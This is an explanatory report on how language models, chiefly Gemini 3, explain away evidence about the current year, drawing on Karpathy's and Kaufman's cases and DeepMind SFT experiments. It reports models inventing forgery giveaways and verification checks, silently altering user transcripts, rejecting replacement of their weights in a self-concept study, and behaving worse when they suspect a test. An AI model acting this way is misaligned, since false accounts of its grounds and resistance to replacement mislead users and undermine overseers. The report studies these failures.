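# How language models explain away evidence that conflicts with their self-model

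## What a language model can know about itself, and what explaining evidence away means

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict which words come next, then train it further to answer questions as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask these assistants about themselves and their situation, including which version they are, what today's date is, how far their knowledge reaches, and whether they wrote a certain piece of code. The assistants generally answer in the first person and without much hesitation.

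Some of those answers are wrong. When given good evidence that an answer about itself is wrong, a model will sometimes keep the answer and produce a reason to discount the evidence, as Google's Gemini 3 did when it disputed that the year was 2025. Whether this is bad reasoning depends on what information the model had, which in turn depends on how a model can get facts about itself.

### Where facts about a model come from

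Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a fixed collection of text. It supplies nearly everything a model can state about the world but almost nothing about the model itself, because the text has to exist before the model does, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) pointed out in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*. ChatGPT could give a good deal of information about GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, because people had spent years writing about it, but nobody had yet written about the model behind ChatGPT.

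The same goes for the facts that users ask about. People write about a model by name mostly after its release, so the collection may contain plenty of text about older models in the family but almost none about the new one. The knowledge cutoff (the date after which the training text contains little or nothing) is a property of the whole collection, and no document in it records where it stops. The model's release is still in the future when the developer gathers the text.

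A language model is always released some time after its training data ends. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* gives January 2026 as the end of that model's training data, June 9, 2026 as its release date, and June 9, 2027 as its earliest retirement date. If the model took the last month of its training data for the present, it would be wrong by more than four months at release and by more than sixteen by the earliest retirement date. The gap at release is shorter for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, which came out in September and October 2026. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the end of their training data.

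Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant with a name and a manner. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns from example answers. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, the user's words fill one turn of a dialogue, and the model writes the next turn for a character called the Assistant. Before post-training, this is pure role-play that draws on the many real and fictional people the model learned to simulate in pre-training. Post-training then adjusts how the character responds.

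So post-training can teach a model whatever the developer knows by then and chooses to include, such as its name, its maker and a habit of admitting doubt, but not what happens to the model afterwards. It also doesn't always teach the model much about itself. When Willison used the API, the interface through which other programs send text to a model, to ask Claude Opus 4 what model it was, the reply named Claude and Anthropic but gave no version.

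The system prompt, which contains instructions and facts that a developer places before the user's first message, supplies some of the missing information. The English text in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page, includes the model's name, its place in the Claude family, a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of June 2026, and a slot for the current date. Anthropic also instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from June 2026 would when talking to someone from today.

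A system prompt can even include information about a model's siblings. Willison (2026) reproduced a passage from Claude Opus 5's prompt about two of them, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic released them on June 9, 2026, suspended access three days later to comply with US export controls, and restored it on July 1. The passage says that Claude "knows about them only from this notice".

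A system prompt contains whatever someone wrote in it, and it can go out of date if nobody updates it. The Fable 5.1 prompt, dated September 1, names Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 among the most recent Claude models, but by October Anthropic (2026) had released a 5.5 version of all three. The prompt may also be missing. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the prompt gives Claude the date in the company's own apps, and that updates to the prompt do not apply to the API.

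Another source of information is the conversation itself, which includes the user's messages, any documents or search results, and the assistant's own earlier turns. It can contain any fact, including this morning's news, or any falsehood. It is often the only record of a model's past actions, but an imperfect one, because the model may not have written all of the assistant's earlier turns. Users of Claude can switch models mid-conversation, and Anthropic warns in the Fable 5.1 prompt that earlier messages claiming a different identity or cutoff "may be accurate". A developer can also write text into the model's turn as if the model had produced it, which practitioners call a prefill.

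Many models also write a reasoning trace, the text that leads up to an answer, which the developer may show in full or only in summary. A trace can reveal an assumption ("my training text ends in 2024, so it is probably 2024"), which makes it very useful to anyone studying these cases. But it adds no outside facts, since the model composes it from what the other channels supplied, and it is not a recording of the computation. Whether models can also introspect (report an internal state by way of that state itself), and so have privileged access to facts that an outside observer lacks, is a question for experiments. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It describes a case where the mechanism for judging whether the model knows an entity appeared to run separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about that entity, and a model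 built this way can answer a question about its own knowledge without accessing that knowledge.

### The self-model

The assumptions a model picks up about itself through these channels may conflict. A model's self-model is the set of assumptions about itself that its answers and reasoning express, such as its name, maker, date, knowledge and past actions. If a model subtracts birth years from 2024, treats an election in 2025 as upcoming and answers "2024" to a question about the date, then its self-model includes the assumption that the current year is 2024. This definition refers only to text that anyone can read, so it doesn't require the model to be conscious or to hold beliefs the way a person does. When this report says that a model "believes" something, it means that the model's answers and reasoning express that assumption.

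Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, take the same approach to a narrower notion, a model's "self-conception", meaning what the word "I" refers to and what it would take for that thing to persist. They fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 short question-and-answer pairs for each of five self-conceptions, and filtered the pairs to exclude any preference, value judgment or claim about experience. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to replace and delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the same models without the fine-tuning. The models made these choices in one-message scenarios and did not act in the world. Still, training on plain statements was enough to give them an assumption about themselves, which then affected decisions that the training had never demonstrated.

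A self-model in this sense can be wrong, and it can also be rather impersonal. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) reserve the term for knowledge specific to the model speaking, and they found little of it. They asked twelve models to predict their own behavior on nine sets of tests. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated with their measured behavior at only 0.24. Predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and state it in the first person. Under the broader definition used here, that theory makes up much of the self-model.

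### Confabulation, lying, error and role-play

In March 2023 a user asked Bard, then Google's chatbot, where its training data came from. Bard listed Gmail under the heading "Google's internal data". Google denied that Bard was trained on Gmail, and Willison noted that the published description of the underlying model mentions public dialogue and web documents. His explanation is that "Google Search" and "Gmail" are likely to follow the words "Google's internal data". Bard did not have the fact, so it produced likely words instead. This is confabulation, a false account of oneself, given fluently and without intent to deceive, that fills a gap in what one can know.

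A liar, by contrast, knows the truth and asserts something else. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to assert claims it knows to be false. An ordinary factual error concerns the world rather than the speaker, as when a model gives the wrong year for a battle because it learned the date badly. Anthropic measures factual errors with questions on 41 subjects, and lying with MASK, a public test of whether a model will say what it believes is false under pressure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on the factual questions, using a score that weighs right answers against wrong ones, but did worse on MASK.

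Role-play involves no fault. If a user asks for a story told by a ship's captain in 1805, the model can give the year as 1805 in the captain's voice, but it should drop the claim when the user steps outside the story and asks for the real date. If the Assistant is itself a character, as Anthropic proposes, role-play is harder to distinguish from self-report than it seems, but the test still works for Bard because its user had not set up a story. Separating confabulation from lying is harder in practice because it takes evidence about what the model represents as true, which a transcript alone may not supply.

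### Stockings and lost years

The word "confabulation" and the idea behind it come from the study of people. Clinicians use the word for false memories that a patient produces without intending to deceive. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, such patients strongly resist being confronted with the truth. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old man, C, with a memory disorder caused by heavy drinking. In a London hospital in the early 2000s, C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. His answers were also inconsistent with each other, since he named Margaret Thatcher as prime minister and Richard Nixon as president, and they never held those offices at the same time. He said he had not seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated,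 but his brother was visiting him every week.

Healthy people do something milder. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered. (The psychologists had not planned this. They had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments.)

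Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for their reasons consult a general theory of what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than looking inward, and are right when the theory happens to be right. Another of their experiments supports this better than the stockings experiment does. They had 152 students read an extract from a novel, with or without certain vivid passages. The passages made no detectable difference to the emotional impact that readers reported. Yet readers who had seen the passages said the passages had increased the impact, and readers who had not seen them predicted almost exactly the same effect. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar in language models half a century later, when a model's answers about AI agents in general predicted its behavior as well as its answers about itself.

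*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical lesson. It argues that defenders of that lesson confuse the psychological causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and introspection with reasoning and retrospection. On this view, the shoppers' failure to notice a cause of their choice doesn't prove that they misperceived the process of choosing. Similarly, a model might correctly report that its answers lean towards 2024 without being able to say why.

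*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) claims only that model outputs may show a "structural analog" of confabulation: plausible explanations with no connection to the actual causes. That caution seems right, because confabulating patients sincerely believe their stories, and nothing comparable is established for models. C had once kept track of the years, and Kopelman attributes his confabulation to shrinkage of his frontal cortex, whereas a model never had a record of its own release, and its confabulations come from the normal working of a system trained to produce plausible text. Correction may also be far easier for models. A developer can put the date at the start of every conversation, but weekly visits did not change C's story about his brother.

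Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a person's confabulated memory can be true by accident, and that it counts as confabulation because it has no causal link to the past event. Likewise, a language model does not show self-knowledge by guessing its version number correctly.

### Explaining away, in numbers

C's emigrated brother fills a gap and also protects a belief ("I have not seen him for a long time") by supplying a cause that would make the belief reasonable. More generally, explaining away means keeping a belief by attributing contrary evidence to another cause, such as forgery, fiction or a test. It can be justified. Someone who receives a letter announcing a lottery win and concludes that the letter is a scam has explained away the evidence and is almost certainly right.

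Bayes' rule shows when the move is sound. It gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence (the posterior) from its probability before (the prior) and from how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis. The numbers that follow are made up for illustration. Suppose a model gives 2% to "it is late 2025" and 98% to "it is still 2024". A user shows it news articles from 2025. If it really is late 2025, the chance of seeing such articles is 0.9. If it is still 2024, someone must have staged them, and the chance of that is 0.05. Then:

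P(2025 | articles) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

The articles raise the probability that it is 2025 from 2% to 27%, so 2024 is still more likely. They also raise the probability that it is 2024 *and* someone staged the articles. Before the articles appeared, the probability that it was 2024 and someone would stage them was 0.98 × 0.05, or about 5%. Now it is 73%. Forgery has become the most probable explanation for the articles through correct arithmetic alone, without any motivated reasoning.

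With a prior of 60% and everything else unchanged, including the suspicion of staging, the same articles give a probability of 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.02), or about 96%. The two models disagree only because they started with different priors.

Showing the doubtful model more articles helps little, because whoever staged one article could stage ten. Each article is 18 times more likely in 2025 than in 2024, so if the articles were independent evidence, two would raise the model's probability that it is 2025 from 2% to 87%, and three would raise it to 99%. But suppose that a forger who makes one article goes on to make ten in nine cases out of ten, and that ten articles are as easy to supply as one if it really is 2025. The probability of seeing all ten if it is still 2024 is then 0.045, compared with 0.05 for a single article, so the posterior rises only from 27% to 29%. Evidence that the forger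 could not easily produce would help more. If the model saw one article and a check that a forger could fake only one time in ten, and that would always pass if it really were 2025, the posterior would rise to about 79%. A model that looks stubborn because it dismisses article after article may only be treating them all as the work of one forger.

The suspicion of staging has some basis, since developers do run staged tests. Anthropic, for example, ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in a single honesty test of Claude Sonnet 5.5. The 2% is much harder to defend. Developers release models months after the training text ends and keep them in service for a year or more, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on the last year in its training text fails to account for a well-known fact about its situation. Chacón Sartori suggests a possible explanation, not yet established, that patterns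 from training dominate a model's output when the signals in its input are weak. This plausibly applies to the date, because most conversations contain only faint hints of it.

A real case has the same structure. According to Willison, the system prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, inaugurated on January 20, 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. The model's knowledge stopped too early, and it had learned that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. A true report that he was president therefore resembled a false claim the model already knew, which gave it an alternative cause for the report.

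Dismissing good evidence can therefore follow from sound updating on a bad prior, and the repair is to fix the prior. Inventing "signs of forgery" is a separate fault. In the example, the model can justifiably say that the articles are probably staged, because it gives 2025 a low probability. But if it says it has spotted a doctored logo that doesn't exist, it is confabulating, because it gives a false account of its grounds, even though the arithmetic supports its conclusion. The invention also corrupts later reasoning. Suppose the model treats the imaginary logo as a new observation, three times likelier if the articles are forged than if they are real. Its probability for 2025 then falls from 27% to 11% without any new evidence.

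## Gemini 3 and the disputed year

Google released Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI cofounder Andrej Karpathy had tried it the day before through early access. He told the model that the year was 2025, and it would not accept this. People shared the story because it was funny, but it also shows a model assuming the wrong date and then inventing reasons to keep that assumption.

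### Karpathy's exchange

*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review of the model, reproduces Karpathy's X post about the argument, in which he wrote that the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". When he supplied articles and images from what the model took to be the future, it insisted that they were all fake and accused him of producing them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were machine-made and explained what the "dead giveaways" were. When he showed it results from Google Image Search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that AI had generated those too.

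Karpathy later realized that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the reply in Karpathy's screenshot included "You were right about everything. My internal clock was wrong." The model reviewed the articles and images again, accepted that they were real, and apologized for "gaslighting" him.

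The model also wrote that its pre-training data "clearly ended in 2024", so it had been completely convinced that it was in the past until it reached the live web. This explanation is plausible, but anyone who had read the conversation could have written it, so it isn't evidence that the model found the cause by introspection. It also leaves out the gap between the end of a model's training text and its release. Google's *Gemini 3 की डेवलपर गाइड*, the Hindi edition of its developer guide, lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for two close relatives, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. If the same date holds for the model Karpathy used, the gap was roughly ten months.

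One search may have changed the model's answer where many articles had failed because a single forger could not easily fake the search results. A user controls what he pastes into a conversation but not what a search tool returns. If this explanation is right, the reversal was good reasoning, and so, in part, was the earlier refusal to accept the articles. Alternatively, the model may simply defer to its tools, and might have reversed itself just as quickly after a false search result. The review gives this second explanation some support, since it describes Gemini 3 Pro as generally willing to reverse itself. Feeding the model false search results would help to separate the two explanations, but Karpathy was trying out a new product and did not run such a test.

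He also suspected that he had an early version of the model "with a stale system prompt". If that prompt gave an old date, the model had conflicting dates from the developer and a user, and relying on the developer's would have been fairly sensible. But a stale prompt can't fully explain the doubts, because they also appeared months later in conversations where the prompt gave the correct date.

### Satire, simulation, forecast, bad clock

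On February 12, 2026, the blogger Jeff Kaufman published reasoning traces from Gemini 3 Pro in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. He used the model at work alongside Claude and ChatGPT, and had noticed that it had trouble accepting anything that had changed since its training. He asked it ordinary questions about current events, with search available, and then looked at the trace behind each answer.

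One question was who leads the Department of War. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its trace it treated the news items it had found as "red flags" because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term with JD Vance as vice president. It concluded that they looked like an alternate reality or satire. Satire was an unlikely explanation, since one of the items came from SpaceForce.mil and only the US military can use .mil web addresses.

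Kaufman also asked about the vice president hosting an episode of *The Charlie Kirk Show* from the White House. This time the model decided that the search results were "almost certainly simulated" and that someone was testing how it handled information about the future. The prompt correctly gave the current time as February 12, 2026, which was the most direct evidence against the model's assumption that it was 2024. The model took the date as further evidence of a test, an inference that only works if it had already assumed the year was 2024.

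When Kaufman asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, a single trace from the model included several possible explanations: the prompt was a request for predictions, "2026" was a fictional setting, or the system clock was wrong. Another was "a future model with future data", which is close to the truth, since any deployed model runs after its training text was written. The model then proceeded as if the user wanted a forecast written as current news.

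A careful reasoner with an odd piece of evidence would also list several explanations. The problem seems to be that the choice among them hardly matters to the model. Forgery implies that someone is lying to it, satire implies that nobody is, and a broken clock implies that the articles might be accurate and the prompt wrong. Each explanation should lead the model to check something different. In practice, it sticks with 2024 and changes its explanation to fit whatever it has just been shown.

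The explanation that the user wants a forecast is probably the most dangerous one to act on, because a model that thinks it is forecasting can justify making things up. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, may describe a case of this. The user was working in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, and accepted Gemini's offer to add links supporting some claims about a war. None of the links worked, and the model then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The date confusion may not have caused the bad links, since language models also invent links without it. However, the Gemini web app gave the same user several current, high-quality links.

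Gemini 3 treated other AI models the same way as other news. When Kaufman asked which language models were at the frontier, the trace described GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative, "future" models from "fictional projections", although Kaufman was using GPT-5.2 at work that month. Reviewers were already comparing Gemini 3 with Grok 4 when Gemini 3 came out, so if Grok 4 was too recent to exist, Gemini 3 was too. The trace doesn't mention this, which suggests that the assumption about the year was never connected to the fact that Gemini 3 was itself a new product.

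A smaller model in the same family changed users' text to fit a similar assumption. In *gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview ignores system prompt constraints*, a developer reported that he was using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to clean up transcripts by removing filler words and fixing punctuation. When a speaker mentioned Claude Sonnet 5, the model changed it to Sonnet 3.5, and it changed Opus 4 to Opus 3. It replaced correct names with outdated ones without expressing doubt or giving an explanation, and a user is much less likely to notice that than an argument about forged articles.

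Kaufman's own cases were milder. His impression from regular use, not a count, was that Gemini 3 Pro "does nearly always get to a reasonable answer". The main drawback he found was the time and text it used to build a hypothetical world to answer in. In the trace about the vice president, the model planned to answer from the search results "as 'current reality'" while treating them as simulated in its reasoning. A user who saw only the answer couldn't tell. Scoring only final answers would therefore miss nearly everything Kaufman found, though scoring traces would flag many conversations that ended well.

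### How far the suspicion is reasonable

The model had good reason to give some probability to being in a staged test, because Google, like Anthropic, runs such tests on its models. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes tests in which the model solved three of eleven challenges on situational awareness (roughly, working out facts about one's own circumstances) and one of four on stealth. Outside groups also tested an earlier version of the model with scenarios they had invented, including an exercise on chemical and biological weapons.

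Developers also teach models to resist manipulation. Google (2026) mentions hardening its agentic systems, which act on a user's behalf, "against adversarial manipulation". A commenter on Kaufman's post wondered whether the trouble with dates is a side effect of this kind of work, which is a sensible guess but only a guess. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the model will read, such as a web page, to take control of the model. The commenter's understanding was that these attacks often involve convincing the model of something weird about its situation. A model that has learned to resist weird claims might also resist true ones, and a second Trump term with an unfamiliar vice president could sound weird to a model whose knowledge stops too early.

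Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* documents a related habit, in which the model may fall back on its training data instead of following a prompt that contradicts real-world facts. The guide's example is a prompt stating that crabs are fictional and have never existed. Rejecting that claim is reasonable, but the same habit can make the model reject a true claim about last month's election, because the two can look much the same to a model that has encountered neither.

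All of this supports saying "I can't verify these articles", and perhaps even "I think someone staged these articles", but it doesn't support the giveaways the model claimed to find. The Wikipedia entries Karpathy showed the model were real, so nothing in them could reveal that he had generated them. The model either described details that weren't there or misread real ones, and Karpathy's account fits both explanations. The thumbnails may have had odd edges or smudged lettering, as small compressed images often do.

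Even a real smudge is evidence of forgery only if forged images have such smudges more often than genuine ones. A simple way to test the model's giveaways is to show it genuine articles from 2023, which its assumption about the year gives it no reason to doubt, and ask whether they are fake. If it finds just as many giveaways there, they don't help it tell forged articles from genuine ones. If it finds them only in articles with later dates, it is reacting to the date and not to the details it cites. Either result would show that the giveaways added nothing to the case for 2024, however likely staging was to begin with.

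An earlier Gemini model produced an even clearer example of invented evidence. In another forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Web browsing cutoff of June 20, 2024?*, a user gave the model documents describing events in early 2025 and told it that the date was March 31, 2025. The model replied that checks against the *New York Times*, the Associated Press and timeanddate.com "consistently" showed the date to be June 20, 2024, and it presented these checks as the strongest part of its argument. A live check of timeanddate.com would have shown the right date, so the model had either read an old copy or never made the check. It also treated its failure to open a web address from 2025 as evidence that the page lay in the future, though web pages fail to open for many other reasons.

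Even if Gemini 3 had been right that it was in a test, it would not follow that the year was 2024. People run tests every year, including the current one, and have no special reason to lie about the date. In the traces, Gemini 3 moves from "this is a test" to "this date is false" as if the first claim implied the second.

The model's experience is also a misleading guide to how likely a test is. Everything that shaped it during training happened before its release, so if it judges its present situation by what it has met so far, it will conclude that it is still in development. Every copy of the model would reach the same conclusion in every conversation with a real user, and every one of them would be wrong. (Gemini 2.5 Pro went further in one long-running public experiment and decided that a hostile, intelligent adversary was manipulating its environment.)

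Believing it is in a test may make a model behave worse, although some readers of Kaufman's post joked that AI systems will behave well if the world stays strange enough to seem like a test. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes takes undesired actions in tests of its behavior even after reasoning that the environment is contrived, and that this reasoning sometimes makes such actions more frequent. Typically, the model had taken the environment for a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or for a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. A model that treats a real task the same way could do serious damage while believing its actions have no consequences.

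### Where the trait comes from

A natural first guess is that the doubt comes straight from the age of the training text, which is how the model explained itself to Karpathy. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, tested this and several other guesses in an informal research update of June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*

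The team came to the question through a practical problem. Developers often use another model, known as the teacher, to write the example answers for SFT. The team found that when some of these answers show an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy of deleting them and training again works surprisingly badly. In a companion piece, Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, they had also found that SFT matters more than they expected. They took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the released versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on a range of safety tests, so reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for good results, seemed to account for little of the behavior.

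To measure date confusion, the team wrote 800 prompts that asked the model to summarize documents dated 2026. A second model then checked whether each response expressed skepticism, in the thoughts or the answer, that it really was 2026. The score is the percentage of responses that did. It includes the cases Kaufman noticed, where the model expresses doubt only in its thoughts and the answer is fine.

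The team listed seven possible reasons why a trait might survive filtering. One is that the trait comes from the pre-trained model and no SFT would remove it. Two concern the prompts, which might fail to cover the relevant situations or might be odd enough to push the model into strange habits. The other four concern the answers, which might pass on the trait in mild forms that a filter misses, through hidden patterns in unrelated text, or by suggesting a certain kind of assistant. To tell these explanations apart, the team needed a second set of training data that did not produce the trait. They used data from Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI that doesn't show date confusion after its own SFT.

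They picked 10,000 prompts at random from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers to them. One set was the answers Olmo had originally learned from, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They generated the other three with Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Then they trained the pre-trained version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set, so that only the answers differed between runs.

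The student still doubted the date when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but not when trained on Olmo's original answers. Kimi's and GLM's answers also showed this contrast with Gemini's, so it was not peculiar to the Olmo set. In general, students with more confused teachers were more confused, though always less so than the teacher.

This suggests that an old training cutoff isn't enough by itself to make a model dispute the year. These students all had the same pre-training, with the same cutoff, and read the same documents from 2026, but not all of them disputed the year. The cutoff is surely part of the cause, since a model trained on text from 2026 would be less surprised by the documents, but something in the answers determines whether the surprise turns into disbelief.

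The team then looked for the answers responsible. As a baseline, they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random in different proportions, and date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share. Next they picked out the prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. There were 734 of these, about 7% of the total. If they were no different from the rest, using Gemini's answers for them alone should produce only about 7% of the full effect. The team tried four combinations:

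| Answers to the 734 date-related prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Olmo's original answers | Present |
| Olmo's original answers | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Absent |
| None (prompts removed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Almost the same as with all of Gemini's answers |
| None (prompts removed) | Olmo's original answers | Almost the same as with all of Olmo's answers |

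Gemini's 734 answers to the date-related prompts are enough to produce the trait, and replacing them with Olmo's is enough to remove it. Yet deleting them has almost no effect. This seems contradictory at first, because if those answers produce the trait, deleting them should remove it.

The result makes more sense given what the student has learned about dates in each case. After the removal, it has no examples of how to handle a date, but it still has more than nine thousand other answers in Gemini's manner. When it meets a document from 2026, it extrapolates from those answers and does roughly what Gemini would do. Google DeepMind describes this as adjacent behavior leaking in to fill the gap. After the replacement, the student has 734 examples of another model dealing with dates, presumably without disputing them, and it follows those. A developer who wants a model to stop disputing the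 year should therefore show it what to do with a date it doesn't expect, rather than just delete the bad examples.

The team ran the same procedure on other groups of prompts: those where an answer refused the request (210), refusals from one safety dataset (89), those where an answer involved role-play (540), and those where an answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation (2,327). No group changed date confusion more than expected for its size, but almost all of them changed how often the model resorted to blackmail in a staged test.

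If Gemini doubted the year because it generally suspects that it is in a simulation, the answers that express this suspicion should have had an outsized effect on date confusion, and they didn't. Instead, the model seems to acquire a specific habit of doubting dates, and the talk of tests and simulations in its traces seems to come afterwards, to justify the doubt. This inference is tentative because it rests on one negative result and on a category that is probably loose, since it covers almost a quarter of ordinary training prompts.

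The results on date confusion count against several of the seven hypotheses. Pre-training does not fix the trait in place, since the same pre-trained model loses it when the training answers change. Gemini's own SFT prompts are not necessary either, since Gemini's answers to Olmo's prompts also produce it. The results also count against *subliminal learning*, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data. This effect occurs when both models started from the same initial weights, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. Finally, the results count against the idea that a single quality of "Gemini-ness" brings all of the family's quirks with it. The team also measured how much negative emotion the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong, and this barely depended on the teacher.

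Two explanations of the leak remain. The first is that the student infers from the other answers what kind of assistant would write them, and that kind of assistant also doubts dates. The second is that the remaining answers contain faint versions of the same habit that no filter catches, and the student generalizes from those in the ordinary way. The team considers the smooth rise in the random mixtures mild evidence for the first explanation, but they don't claim to have settled the question, and they still can't identify the data points that carry the trait.

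The experiment also doesn't explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro acquired the habit that Gemini 3 Flash can pick up from its answers. The habit is older than Gemini 3. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a forum thread about the earlier generation, one user complained that Gemini 2 models either insisted that 2025 was the future or treated anything newer than their knowledge as a typo. Another warned of wasting time on a programming problem because the model kept blaming a wrong system date. If each generation learns partly from the previous one's answers, the habit could outlast its original cause, which might well have been RL or training against manipulation. The companion study can't rule this out, because it only compared stages within one generation.

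Two further limits matter for Karpathy's case. The score counts "I can't confirm that it is 2026" and "this logo is obviously fake" the same, so the experiment explains where the doubt comes from but not where the supposed giveaways come from. The score also measures only what the model writes, so a student that stops voicing doubt may have stopped assuming that it is 2024, or it may have learned to accept a document's date without changing how it represents the year.

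### Later Gemini models

Gemini models continued to doubt the date after the November release. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the teacher in its experiment, the model expressed more doubt about 2026 than the student it trained. In *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future*, a user of Google's AI Studio reported that when they showed the model a picture of a log with a 2026 date, it concluded that the log had a bug. A reply in the thread called this a known issue and recommended stating the date in the prompt. This is good advice, but it doesn't always work, since the prompt behind Kaufman's trace about the vice president stated the date and the model took that as a sign of a test.

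Google's models may not be unusual in doubting the date. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test on two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models showed disbelief about the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The reader gave no figures and asked the team to publish its 800 prompts so that others could run the proper test.

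Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026, at first only to a small group of early testers, according to Wright's *Google Is Already Having Problems With Its Latest AI Model* (2026). It is not yet known whether this model still disputes the year. Running the 800 prompts on it would largely answer this, if the documents were replaced with ones dated after its own training text ends.

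## How models represent the current year

A model may stop disputing that it is 2026 but still treat 2026 as the future. Checking for this requires a way to measure which year the model takes as the present without asking it for the date. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University built such a measure in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), which cites Karpathy's argument with Gemini as one reason the question matters. They found that a model can treat two different years as the current one at the same time, and that changing one often doesn't change the other.

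### The year a model implies and the year it states

The measure relies on verb tense. After the words "In 1960 there", a model will most likely continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2090 there", it is more likely to write "will". Somewhere in between, the odds tip away from the past forms. The *associative current year* is the year in which they tip:

associative year = the first year y for which P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will), given "In y there"

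In a hypothetical example, a model gives the past forms 60% of the probability and the present and future forms 32% after "In 2021 there". The split is 50% to 43% after "In 2022 there" and 39% to 54% after "In 2023 there", so the model's associative year is 2023. Present and future forms count together because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five verbs cover over 90% of the probability on average in every model in the main comparison.

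The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers.

The associative year stayed consistent when the team changed the sentence, and the shift in tense also appeared when the verb came before the year ("The party was fun in 2019"). Results for factual questions were much less consistent. The team asked two sizes of OLMo2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, about 18 facts that change regularly, such as which city most recently hosted the Summer Olympics. Before post-training, the models gave the answer that was right at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an outdated answer 81% of the time. An earlier paper, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), found a similar lag in Meta's Llama 2. Its training text ran to September 2022, but its answers to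 questions about changing facts fitted 2019 best.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how similar pairs of years are, on the theory that a model should distinguish years most sharply near its own present. Their estimates of the present were 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues warn that other factors influence these estimates, and 2010 looks wrong, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B has an associative year of 2022.

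### How well the verbs track the training text

van Adrichem and colleagues measured the associative year in 13 base models, meaning models that have been through pre-training only. On average it was 0.85 years (about ten months) away from the end of the training text. An older method, which looks for the period whose text surprises the model least (measured by *perplexity*), was off by 2.71 years on the same models.

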